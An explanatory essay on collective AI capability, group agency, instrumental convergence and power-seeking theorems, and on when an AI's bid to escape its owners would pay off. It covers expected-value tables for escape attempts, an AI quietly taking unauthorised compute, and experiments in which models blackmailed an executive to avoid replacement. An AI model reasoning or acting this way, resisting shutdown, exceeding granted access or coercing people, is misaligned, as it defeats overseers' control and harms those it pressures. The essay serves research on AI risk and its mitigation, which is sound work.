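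In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023), Rosenberg and colleagues asked 241 people to estimate the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. Individual guesses were off by 55% on average, the average of all the guesses by 25%, and the estimate people reached together using software by 12%. In a 2024 study, groups of about 35 people took a standard IQ test made up of visual puzzles. The groups answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.6% for individuals. The researchers equate the groups' score to an IQ of 128.

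Both results are impressive, but neither is close to superintelligence. About one person in thirty has an IQ of 128 or more. The gumball study had only one question, and most of the improvement came from averaging, which needs no conversation. Puzzles and estimates have definite answers that someone in the group may already have found. Designing a new drug, by contrast, takes years of work in which each step builds on earlier ones, and better discussion is only a small part of that work. Rosenberg's company sells the software, so independent studies on harder problems would be especially useful.

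Groups could also include both people and AI systems. Evans and colleagues call these groups "centaurs", a word chess players used for people who played with computers. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves.

The same could happen in other fields. Genewein and colleagues consider calling a system superintelligent once help from a large group of people no longer improves its results. They decide against this definition, partly because the system would still need people to direct it towards results they find useful. Before a system reaches that point, a group of people and AI systems could be more capable than the AI systems alone. Tomašev and colleagues would still call such a group a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if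 the AI systems set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work.

### When a group counts as one agent

A group can be very capable without having goals as a group. Whether it makes sense to attribute such goals to a group of AI systems matters for takeover, because Karnofsky's argument depends on the systems acting together.

In the best-known account, *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals and can act on them consistently. That consistency can be hard for a group to achieve. Suppose a company's three directors agree to build a factory only if demand will rise and electricity will stay cheap.

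| Director | Will demand rise? | Will electricity stay cheap? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority still votes against the factory. To avoid this, the board could vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows. It would then build a factory that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit conclude that a consistent group sometimes has to hold a view that most of its members reject, which is why they think the view belongs to the group itself.

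*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent if treating it as a single rational agent correctly predicts what it will do, including after someone changes its circumstances. This test does not depend on what goes on inside the group. It extends Dennett's intentional stance to groups.

A simple example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest. Suppose three actions bring rewards of 2, 5 and 9. The critic learns these values and the actor chooses the third action. If the first action's reward then rises to 12, the critic learns the new value and the actor switches to that action. Together they behave exactly like one agent trying to get the reward, even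 though neither part is trying to get it.

Formally, the test compares a detailed model of all the members with a simpler model that has one agent in their place. It needs a rule τ that translates the detailed outcomes V into outcomes of the simple model, V*, and a rule ω that does the same for changes. For every relevant change *y*, the two models must give the same probabilities:

P(τ(V) after change *y*) = P(V* after change ω(*y*))

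This test alone would be too easy to pass, because anything can count as maximising a goal that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also ask whether the supposed agent changes its behaviour when its circumstances change. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group can't pass if each member follows a fixed strategy whatever the others do. Drexler's services might follow fixed strategies if nobody ever updated them, but the proof would no longer apply if developers kept retraining them to work well together.

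The test can also measure how close a group comes to being one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They changed how much the citizens valued pollution, then tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared these predictions with a prediction that pollution levels would stay the same.

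| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report how much they value each level, and pay for the cost their vote imposes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The country adopts the middle choice | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first two rules, the countries behaved very much like single agents. When a randomly chosen citizen made the decisions, treating the countries as agents made predictions worse, although random decisions are hard for any model to predict. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it suggests that the rules connecting a group's members can determine whether the group acts as a single agent, even if the members stay the same.

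The number of members in a group of AI systems may be unclear. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested a test in which someone cuts every cable between two sets of computers. If both sets keep pursuing goals, there were at least two agents before the cut. Copies of a model would easily pass this test, but while connected they might also count as one agent by Jørgensen and colleagues' standard.

None of these tests measures intelligence. An actor-critic system is one agent even if it only plays a trivial game. A market of human-level AI systems might outperform every existing organisation without having any consistent goal. Such a market could meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence and still be unable to plan a takeover, though some of its members might try.

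## The view that a large group of ordinary minds is not a superintelligence

If numbers and organisation were enough to make a group of ordinary minds superintelligent, one might expect large companies to be superintelligent already. Some writers say that companies and states are superintelligent. Others think these organisations show that adding people lets a group do much more work without making it much more intelligent.

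### Companies and states as superintelligences

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), discusses Elon Musk's scenario in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine could be clever enough to do this without considering whether it was a good idea. He then decided that corporations are already such machines. A company's managers can reflect on its goals, but the market doesn't reward them for it. Chiang thinks technologists who fear AI are sincere but are imagining a machine that behaves like their own companies. He worries more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

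The novelist Charles Stross made a similar comparison the same month, in a talk called *Dude, you broke the Future!* He describes corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. A company pursues goals, the law treats it as a person, and it can replace any of its staff, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever it sells, it must bring in revenue or go bust. Unlike Chiang, Stross also takes the comparison as a warning about computers, although he doesn't expect human-like AI soon. Regulators made cars much safer, but they often act too late. For example, the European Union's rule on website cookies took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people. Stross expects the law to do even worse against machines that change faster than companies.

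In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman describes both modern states and corporations as artificial agents with superhuman powers, which people built for their own benefit but can't be sure of controlling. These agents have made people richer and healthier, and have also fought world wars. The economist Glen Weyl uses the word "superintelligence" still more broadly. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he told an audience that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because religions, democracies and cultures can do things that no person can do alone.

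Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that if we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents in pursuit of profit, and some scholars of international relations treat states in a similar way. List suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics.

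An agent can be quite stupid, so being an agent doesn't make an organisation superintelligent. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many organisations are superintelligent, and that they work to become more so by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. It quotes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some organisations are better than the median person at certain things, such as digging oil wells, but he didn't think that any was at least as good as people at everything, including composing music and writing novels. The post replies that only the skills an organisation needs for its own goals should count.

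Both sides agree that an oil company is very good at oil wells and has no special talent for novels. They disagree only about whether the word "superintelligence" requires both. Bostrom's definition sets the bar far above present organisations, so no existing company qualifies, while Weyl's includes almost any lasting institution. In a comment on *The UFAI among us*, another LessWrong post that describes corporations as AIs built out of people, Yudkowsky complained that those who call corporations superintelligences rarely say the same of governments or religions. The complaint doesn't apply to Runciman and Weyl, who do, but it is a fair warning that some people choose the label because they dislike corporations.

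### Tasks a company can and can't divide

In a fuller analysis, Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky considers which tasks a company does better than a person, rather than whether to call it a superintelligence. He says companies are far better at work they can divide among many employees at once. For example, Boeing can design a much better passenger aircraft than any single Boeing engineer could. On other tasks, he thinks a company's performance ranges from worse than an ordinary person's to about that of someone very good at the task.

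He imagines a company as large as Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010, when computers could not yet beat the best professionals. The company could find the strongest player on its staff and let that person choose the moves. It probably couldn't play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion.

Yudkowsky also mentions a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move online and then voted. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have, partly because it often followed the advice of Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American champion. Discussion seems to have raised the crowd's play to the level of its best members or a little above, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's analysis predicts.

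He thinks business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. When a company announces a foolish decision, its share price often falls, which means outsiders saw a mistake that the company missed. Few companies use prediction markets to pool their employees' forecasts, and nobody has found a similar way to combine many people's plans into one excellent plan.

Yudkowsky offers no measurements for this, and the comparison with Go probably makes strategy look harder to divide than it is. A Go player can see the whole board, but a general needs many people to find out where the enemy is, work out how much fuel an advance would use, and prepare for things that might go wrong. Someone still has to choose the plan, but the others' work helps that person choose better.

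### Choosing the best of many ideas

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, extends the argument about strategy. He says a company that had to win at the video game StarCraft could hire the best player in the world, and would then play exactly as well as that player. Several fairly good players sharing control of one army would lose to one excellent player. In other fields, a company can benefit from having different specialists, since one engineer may know engines and another aerodynamics. This makes the company good at more things than any one person, but no better at engines than its best engine designer.

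A company can also ask everyone for an idea and use the best one. Miles illustrates this with a simple model in which each person's ideas have an average quality of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. About one idea in six then scores above 120. If *n* people each suggest one idea, the best of them will on average score:

100 + 20 × m(*n*)

Here m(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten draws to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

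Miles points out that the model overstates the gain, because somebody has to recognise which idea is best and people who work on the same problem tend to have similar ideas. In the third column below, the judge's errors are as large as the real differences between ideas, which multiplies the gain by about 0.71. In the last column, the judge is perfect, but three quarters of the variance in quality is common to all the ideas, perhaps because everyone had the same training. This halves the gain.

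| Number of ideas | Perfect judge | Judge who makes errors | Similar ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 | 149 |

A poor judge choosing from a thousand ideas gets a worse result than a perfect judge choosing from a hundred. Even a million people with similar ideas do slightly worse than a hundred people who think independently. A company that wants better ideas may therefore gain more from better judges or more varied staff than from a larger staff.

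Miles's best example of the difficulty of judging is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong. AlphaGo's developers reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. If ten thousand professionals had each proposed a move, one of them might have suggested it, and the others would probably have voted it down.

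Judging is easy in some fields. Software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so a group that produces a million attempted proofs needs only one that works. Rocket designs are much harder to judge. Anyone can tell that a rocket has exploded, but spotting the fault in the blueprints beforehand takes much the same skill as designing a rocket that won't explode. The limit Miles describes is therefore most serious for plans that a group can't easily test before acting on them, which surely include a plan to overthrow humanity.

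His model also leaves out the main way groups make progress, which is by improving one another's ideas, so it fits a single decision much better than decades of research. Thousands of people at Boeing each improved some part of earlier aircraft, and together they produced an airliner that none of them could have proposed as a complete design for colleagues to accept or reject.

AISafety.info argues that research has a similar limit, because ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. This is plausible but impossible to test. The mathematician David Hilbert reached the theory's central equations at almost the same time as Einstein, in November 1915, but he was exceptional too and had heard Einstein lecture on the subject that summer.

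A reader of AISafety.info's article on corporations replied that a well-designed organisation might do more than divide up work, because its members' interactions could imitate a greater mind. This is right in principle. AlphaGo chose its moves by arithmetic, so enough people with pencils could have followed its program and played the 37th move without any of them understanding it. A group can therefore act on an insight that none of its members could recognise, provided that they trust the procedure. But nobody knows how to organise people to do this at a useful speed. AlphaGo's network needed roughly a billion multiplications to assess one position, which would take a million people almost three hours if each did one multiplication every ten seconds, and AlphaGo examined many thousands of positions before it moved.

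Companies can do this with computers. In 2016 Google could play better Go than anyone alive because it owned AlphaGo. The post about intelligence explosions in organisations counts an organisation's computers as part of it, whereas Miles leaves them out to keep the comparison simple. This is another disagreement about words, since under either definition Google's staff could not have beaten Lee without the program.

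### Speed

A bigger group can finish more work in a day, but it can't speed up a series of steps that each depend on the one before. Miles gives the example of simulating a thousand seconds of some process. Ten people can't take a hundred seconds each, because nobody can start simulating one second until the previous one is finished.

Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to complete one piece. Large companies have very high throughput, but their latency is usually worse than one person's because a decision may need several people's approval. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control companies. Stross is less confident, since Uber had operated for eight years before Europe's highest court ruled it was a taxi service.

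AI systems could react much faster than people, but only if each system thought faster than a person. A million copies that think at human speed would take as long as one copy to finish any step they can't divide among themselves.

### Why people have survived powerful organisations

Some argue that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than the powerful companies and states people have lived alongside for centuries. Yudkowsky disagrees because the things that restrain a company mostly depend on the people inside and around it. He writes in Arbital that even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to a plan that killed them. Employees also have their own interests, and those who arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive would risk prison while shareholders got much of the benefit. Every company also needs customers and suppliers, and faces governments and other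 companies whose members think as fast as its own.

But a company staffed by humans doesn't necessarily behave humanely. Scott Alexander points out in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that everyone at Facebook knows people enjoy spending time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. *The UFAI among us* adds that a company's goals can differ from its employees' goals, since an Apple employee wants money for himself while Apple tries to make money for Apple. A commenter replied that Apple's profits go to its shareholders, who are people too. That is true, but it means the company serves its owners' financial interests much more directly than anything else they or its staff care about.

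The East India Company is a more extreme case. By 1803, this British trading company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, and it went on to rule most of India. Its reliance on human staff did not prevent decades of conquest and extortion. But most of its soldiers were Indian, and many of them rebelled in 1857. The British government took over the company's territories the following year. A company's dependence on people seems to protect outsiders poorly, though it makes it hard for the company to act for long against everyone it relies on. This dependence would protect even better against a plan to kill everybody, because the staff would die too.

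A group of AI systems might not have this weakness. List observes that AI systems, once running, don't need human participation the way companies and states do. Runciman thinks that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human origins, and that AI may let them do so. If he is right, the history of companies is poor evidence about how safe a company without people would be.

It is also poor evidence for Chiang's claim that the fear of AI doesn't reflect a real threat. As Alexander replies, stars resemble fusion power stations, but nobody would conclude from this that fusion power is impossible. If companies do harm because they pursue a narrow goal very effectively, that is some reason to worry about other things that might do the same.

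### Companies made of AI copies

Many of a company's weaknesses come from employing people, so we can't learn much from them about the limits of groups in general. *The UFAI among us* observes that companies are good at passing information down a hierarchy and bad at passing it up. Employees may hide bad news to protect their careers, but copies of an AI would have no careers to protect unless someone gave them separate rewards. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company of copies also wouldn't have to lose what an experienced copy knows.

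The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* that even people who expect human-level AI soon focus too much on how clever each system will be and overlook what developers could gain by copying and merging AI workers. He gave himself a 25% chance of being roughly right about how fully automated firms would work.

Carl Shulman's 2010 paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* suggests a more unsettling advantage for groups of software copies of human brains. It argues that competition would favour groups whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, which Shulman calls superorganisms. Their unity could help solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, but could also make them more likely to override human values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin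 Hanson summarises the general argument as the claim that coordination brings huge gains, shared values make it easier, and giving the members shared values has little downside.

Yudkowsky doesn't apply the limits of companies to AI copies either. He says a hostile superintelligence would differ from a company partly because it could run more and more copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. He also expects it to build one very large mind instead of many small ones that have to explain things to each other in words. A group of human-level copies would cooperate perfectly if they shared their goals, but they wouldn't be one larger mind.

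Some limits would remain even if the copies cooperated perfectly. They would still have to wait for one step to finish before starting another that depended on it, and if a plan were too good for one copy to recognise, the others probably wouldn't recognise it either. Copies might choose among ideas less well than people do, because they would tend to think of the same things. Developers could train the copies differently to get more variety, but this might also make it harder for them to cooperate.

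### Whether a group needs better strategy to be dangerous

All this supports the claim that a large group of ordinary minds differs from a quality superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the group would be harmless. One commenter on the post about intelligence explosions objected that organisations are very unlike AI and gain less and less as they grow. Another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway."

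A group that can do much more work than its opponent can win even if the opponent's strategists are just as good. During the Second World War, the United States built about four times as many aircraft as Japan. Japan's commanders planned the attack on Pearl Harbor skilfully, but good planning could not make up for the difference in production. Human-level AI systems could have a similar advantage over people in research, software and manufacturing if they had access to the laboratories and factories. Their strategists would only need to be competent, which human-level systems are by definition.

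Whether to call such a group a superintelligence is a matter of definition, but the two views also differ on an empirical question, whether the group could outplan people. Suppose a developer asks a million copies of a human-level model to design a product and take over a market. If Yudkowsky's analysis of companies also holds for AI, the copies will do the engineering far faster than any rival but choose their overall strategy about as well as one good copy working alone. If Ngo is right that a group of AIs can keep reorganising itself to work better, the copies' strategy should improve as well. Researchers could test this by having increasingly large teams of AI agents play a long strategy game with no quick way to check a plan, and seeing at what size the teams stop getting better.

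## Does having a goal lead an AI of ordinary ability to seek power?

A large workforce of AI systems could outproduce humanity and still be no threat if none had a reason to turn against people. The usual argument that they would have one is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Most people who make this argument have a superintelligence in mind. For a system about as able as a person, whether turning against people makes sense depends largely on its chance of success and on what it could gain by cooperating instead.

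### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was one of the first to set out the argument in detail. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves and prevent changes to their goals, unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies.

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Suppose it plays ten games a day and its owners plan to switch it off in a week. It will play 70 more games if they do, and 3,650 if it stays on for a year. The robot therefore has a reason to stay on, although nobody gave it any wish to survive. It also has a reason to get more computing power to improve its moves, and money to buy that computing power. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew easily understood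 the logic. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) also says that the robot would resist owners who tried to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave instrumental convergence its name and listed five intermediate goals that would help achieve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and nobody would say that people have a drive to file a tax return, even though most have good reasons to do it.

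An agent with a modest goal might still seek more resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count indefinitely. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking didn't require giving up anything else it cared about.

For an AI of ordinary ability, gathering resources on a large scale would take a great deal of effort. Bostrom acknowledges that acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort for agents without easy ways to do it, and that the same may be true for agents competing with others of similar power. A human-level AI would be in both positions. His argument implies that it would have a reason to want more resources, but not that they would be worth fighting people for.

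### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to give the argument a mathematical basis. They represented a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores every situation an agent could be in, and asked what most reward functions would lead the agent to do.

For example, an agent in a small decision tree first chooses whether to shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one permanent outcome. Staying on lets the agent choose between two others, A and B. There are six ways to assign the scores 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes.

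| Score for shutdown | Score for A | Score for B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six because it leads to more outcomes. If it led to 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99% of cases. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions have nothing to do with the game's score, but most still favour avoiding the ghosts, because a dead player can reach only one outcome.

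The general proof works by swapping scores. If a reward function makes the smaller branch best, exchanging that branch's scores with those of a matching part of the larger branch gives a new reward function that favours the larger branch. Every reward function that favours the smaller branch therefore has a partner that favours the larger one, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger branch as the smaller.

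Turner and colleagues also define an agent's power in a situation as its average ability to achieve many different goals from there:

power = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of (best total score from here on − score of the present situation)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. If each outcome's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. By the same reasoning, an agent with ten outcomes to choose from has a power of about 0.91, and one with a hundred has about 0.99.

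So going from ten options to a hundred adds only about 0.08. An agent might sensibly give up that gain if getting the extra options meant risking a fight. The theorem identifies which branch most goals favour when an agent can reach either one without sacrifice or risk. It doesn't measure how much an agent would sacrifice or risk to reach the larger one.

It also assumes that there are finitely many situations, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it acts perfectly for its reward function. The larger branch must contain a copy of the smaller one, and every reshuffling of the scores must count equally. The result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that care about their average reward over the long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would compare the situations immediately ahead and ignore how many lay beyond them.

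In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of perfect choice and showed that a similar tendency holds for many imperfect ways of choosing, as long as changing some setting, such as the goal, would redirect the choice to other outcomes. Counting every setting equally is harder to justify, because developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others. Turner has since warned against using the theorem to forecast how trained AI systems will behave.

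### Wanting power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflates, that resources would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue them. Only the second predicts what an AI will do. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many of his aims, for example, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail.

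Gallow tests the second claim on an imaginary superintelligence whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them brings more resources. But he finds that it tends to favour acts with more predictable results and acts that allow more choices later, and in many decisions it tends to keep its present desires.

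Suppose an AI can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it is certain to take the first prize. If it keeps them, it gets the better of two outcomes. If it changes them, it gets a third outcome, which is the first prize with changed desires. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, the AI will prefer to keep its desires two times out of three.

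The tendency towards more choices is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent can have it without being especially careful to stay alive. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will usually prefer roulette on the first turn, because most of the possible plans start that way.

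Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence is mostly false and supports fears of catastrophe only weakly. But his argument is about an agent that might have any desire, including a dislike of gathering resources. Developers are much more likely to build agents that want particular results, such as winning chess games or increasing a company's sales, and money and computing power help with goals like those. Gallow thinks researchers should study which desires future AI systems are likely to have, if any.

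The philosopher David Thorstad observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who argues that power-seeking AI systems would cause a catastrophe has to show that they would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they would sometimes find power useful.

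Thorstad, who had already criticised such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), also objects to Turner's way of counting. The objection replaces the shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so developers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

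This is a good objection to the theorem, but not to the chess robot example. A robot that wants to play chess has a reason to stay out of Dreamland, and we can see that without counting anything.

Thorstad also doubts that developers will give capable systems such single-minded goals. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand which limits people would want, but weaker evidence about how they will act, because in later experiments some models wrote that an action was wrong and then took it.

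### The timing problem

Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an AI to resist changes to its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. An agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. If it takes those means while it has the goal and then gives the goal up, its later failure to achieve it isn't a failure by its own standards, because it no longer has that goal.

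In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be.

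Another commenter traced the disagreement to two kinds of agent. One judges the whole future by the goal it has now, so it maximises:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

The other judges each moment by whatever goal it will have then:

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

In both sums, sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Vₜ is the agent's goal at that time, with V₀ its present goal. The first agent will normally protect its goal, while the second would want to switch to a goal that is very easy to satisfy, which would make it a poor worker. The commenter therefore expected developers to build something closer to the first, and Southan agreed that this was plausible. But he pointed out that the argument now depended on which kinds of AI people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any intelligent agent.

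### When an attempt pays

These arguments leave open how an agent's incentives change as it becomes more capable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses this in *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* (2025). In his analysis, an AI that wants power as a means to something else has to compare a bid for power with its best peaceful alternative. The comparison depends on how much the AI would value success, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, and how well the AI would do by cooperating.

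A simple version gives success a score of 1, failure a score of 0, and compliance a score of *c*, somewhere in between. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected score of an attempt is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

An attempt is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *c*. Suppose the chess robot has a 1% chance of escaping its owners' control for good. If they let it play a lot of chess, so that complying is worth 0.3, it should comply. If they are about to scrap it, so that complying is worth only 0.005, it should try to escape, even though it will almost certainly fail.

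| Situation | Chance of success now | Value of complying | Does an attempt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak system that can pursue much of its goal in its present job | 1% | 0.3 | No |
| A weak system whose owners are about to scrap it | 1% | 0.005 | Yes |
| A weak system with a 5% chance of surviving unchanged until its chance of success is 40% | 1% | At least 0.02 | No |
| A powerful system that can pursue much of its goal in its present job | 60% | 0.3 | Yes |
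| A powerful system that already gets nearly everything it wants | 60% | 0.95 | No |

The third row shows why a weak system will usually gain by waiting. Even a small chance of surviving until it is much stronger can be worth more than a hopeless attempt today.

A system that expects its developer to replace it soon has less reason to wait before seeking power, though this matters little if it expects its successor to have the same goal. If it expects the successor to have a different goal, complying may gain it almost nothing, and then even a small chance of success is enough reason to try.

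The content of the goal matters as much as the system's strength. A robot whose goal is to play ten games of chess a day can get nearly everything it wants from its owners. A robot whose goal is to turn the whole planet into chessboards can get almost nothing from them, so even a tiny chance of success could make an attempt to overpower them worthwhile. The test also covers Thorstad's point about the bank. If a system objects to overpowering people, it values success at less than 1, and if it objects strongly enough, even certain success wouldn't make an attempt worthwhile.

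The calculation also assumes that the system estimates its chances correctly. If it overestimates them, it could make its attempt too early, much as misjudged strength can lead to war in Fearon's account.

### Small gains at any level of ability

An AI can often gather a few extra resources at very little risk, whereas a bid for control stakes everything on one attempt. Imagine an agent with a 70% chance of finishing a job on time. Taking slightly more computing power than its owners authorised would raise that to 80%, with a 1% chance that someone would notice and stop the job. Its overall chance of finishing would then be 0.99 × 80%, or about 79%. Even a weak system with no interest in controlling anything else would have reason to take the extra computing power, unless it also cares about staying within its instructions. It might not need to break any rules, since it could ask for more.

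Resources gathered in this way could also change the larger decision of whether to try to take control. If the system's chance of success starts at 1%, five doublings would raise it to 32%. If complying is worth 0.3, an attempt would then have the higher expected value, even though the system's goal and intelligence had not changed.

Whether a system would plan this from the start depends on how closely people watched it. If each of the five steps carried a 10% chance that someone would catch the system and shut it down, it would complete all five only 59% of the time. The plan would then have a 19% chance of success, which is worse than complying. People can therefore deter a long plan with checks that would often miss any single step.

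But a system doesn't have to plan the campaign. Its owners might give it more money, computing power and access over the years because it was good at its job, as the supermarkets did in the earlier example. Its chance of success could eventually become high enough to make trying worth more to it than complying, even though no one, including the system, had aimed for that. The same would happen if other AI systems became willing to help it. So there is no single level of intelligence at which seeking power becomes worthwhile.

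### Blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment on whether models will harm people to protect themselves or their goals. The researchers put 16 leading models, from Anthropic and other developers, in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, they told the model to advance American competitiveness. The model then learned from emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive would replace the model that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

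Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models almost never did so when the company's goals matched theirs and the new system would only assist them. Many did when they were threatened with replacement, even if it didn't conflict with their assigned goal. Some wrote that blackmail was unethical before trying it.

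By Carlsmith's test, an attempt looks attractive in this scenario. The model will be gone within hours if it complies, and it has just discovered an easy way to prevent that. The rates therefore show how some models behave when cooperation offers them almost nothing, and are only weak evidence of how often models face that situation.

Francesca Gomez's *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether giving models a better alternative reduces blackmail, using ten models and 66,600 runs. Without any countermeasure, the models resorted to blackmail in 38.7% of runs on average. When they could report their concerns through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.2%. Adding an email about the company's compliance rules lowered the rate to 0.85%. Carlsmith's test predicts the drop, because the channel makes cooperation more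 valuable. But the channel may also have worked by reminding the models how a good employee behaves.

Training has also changed the results. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had never used blackmail in this evaluation. Showing a model examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios helped only a little, but it helped much more when the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well. This supports Thorstad's view that a capable system need not pursue its assigned goal by any means, at least in situations like those researchers test.

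Critics object that the scenarios are artificial. The emails contain little besides an affair and a deadline, so a model might continue the story as a thriller writer would. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares much of this kind of research to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied too heavily on striking anecdotes and too little on controls.

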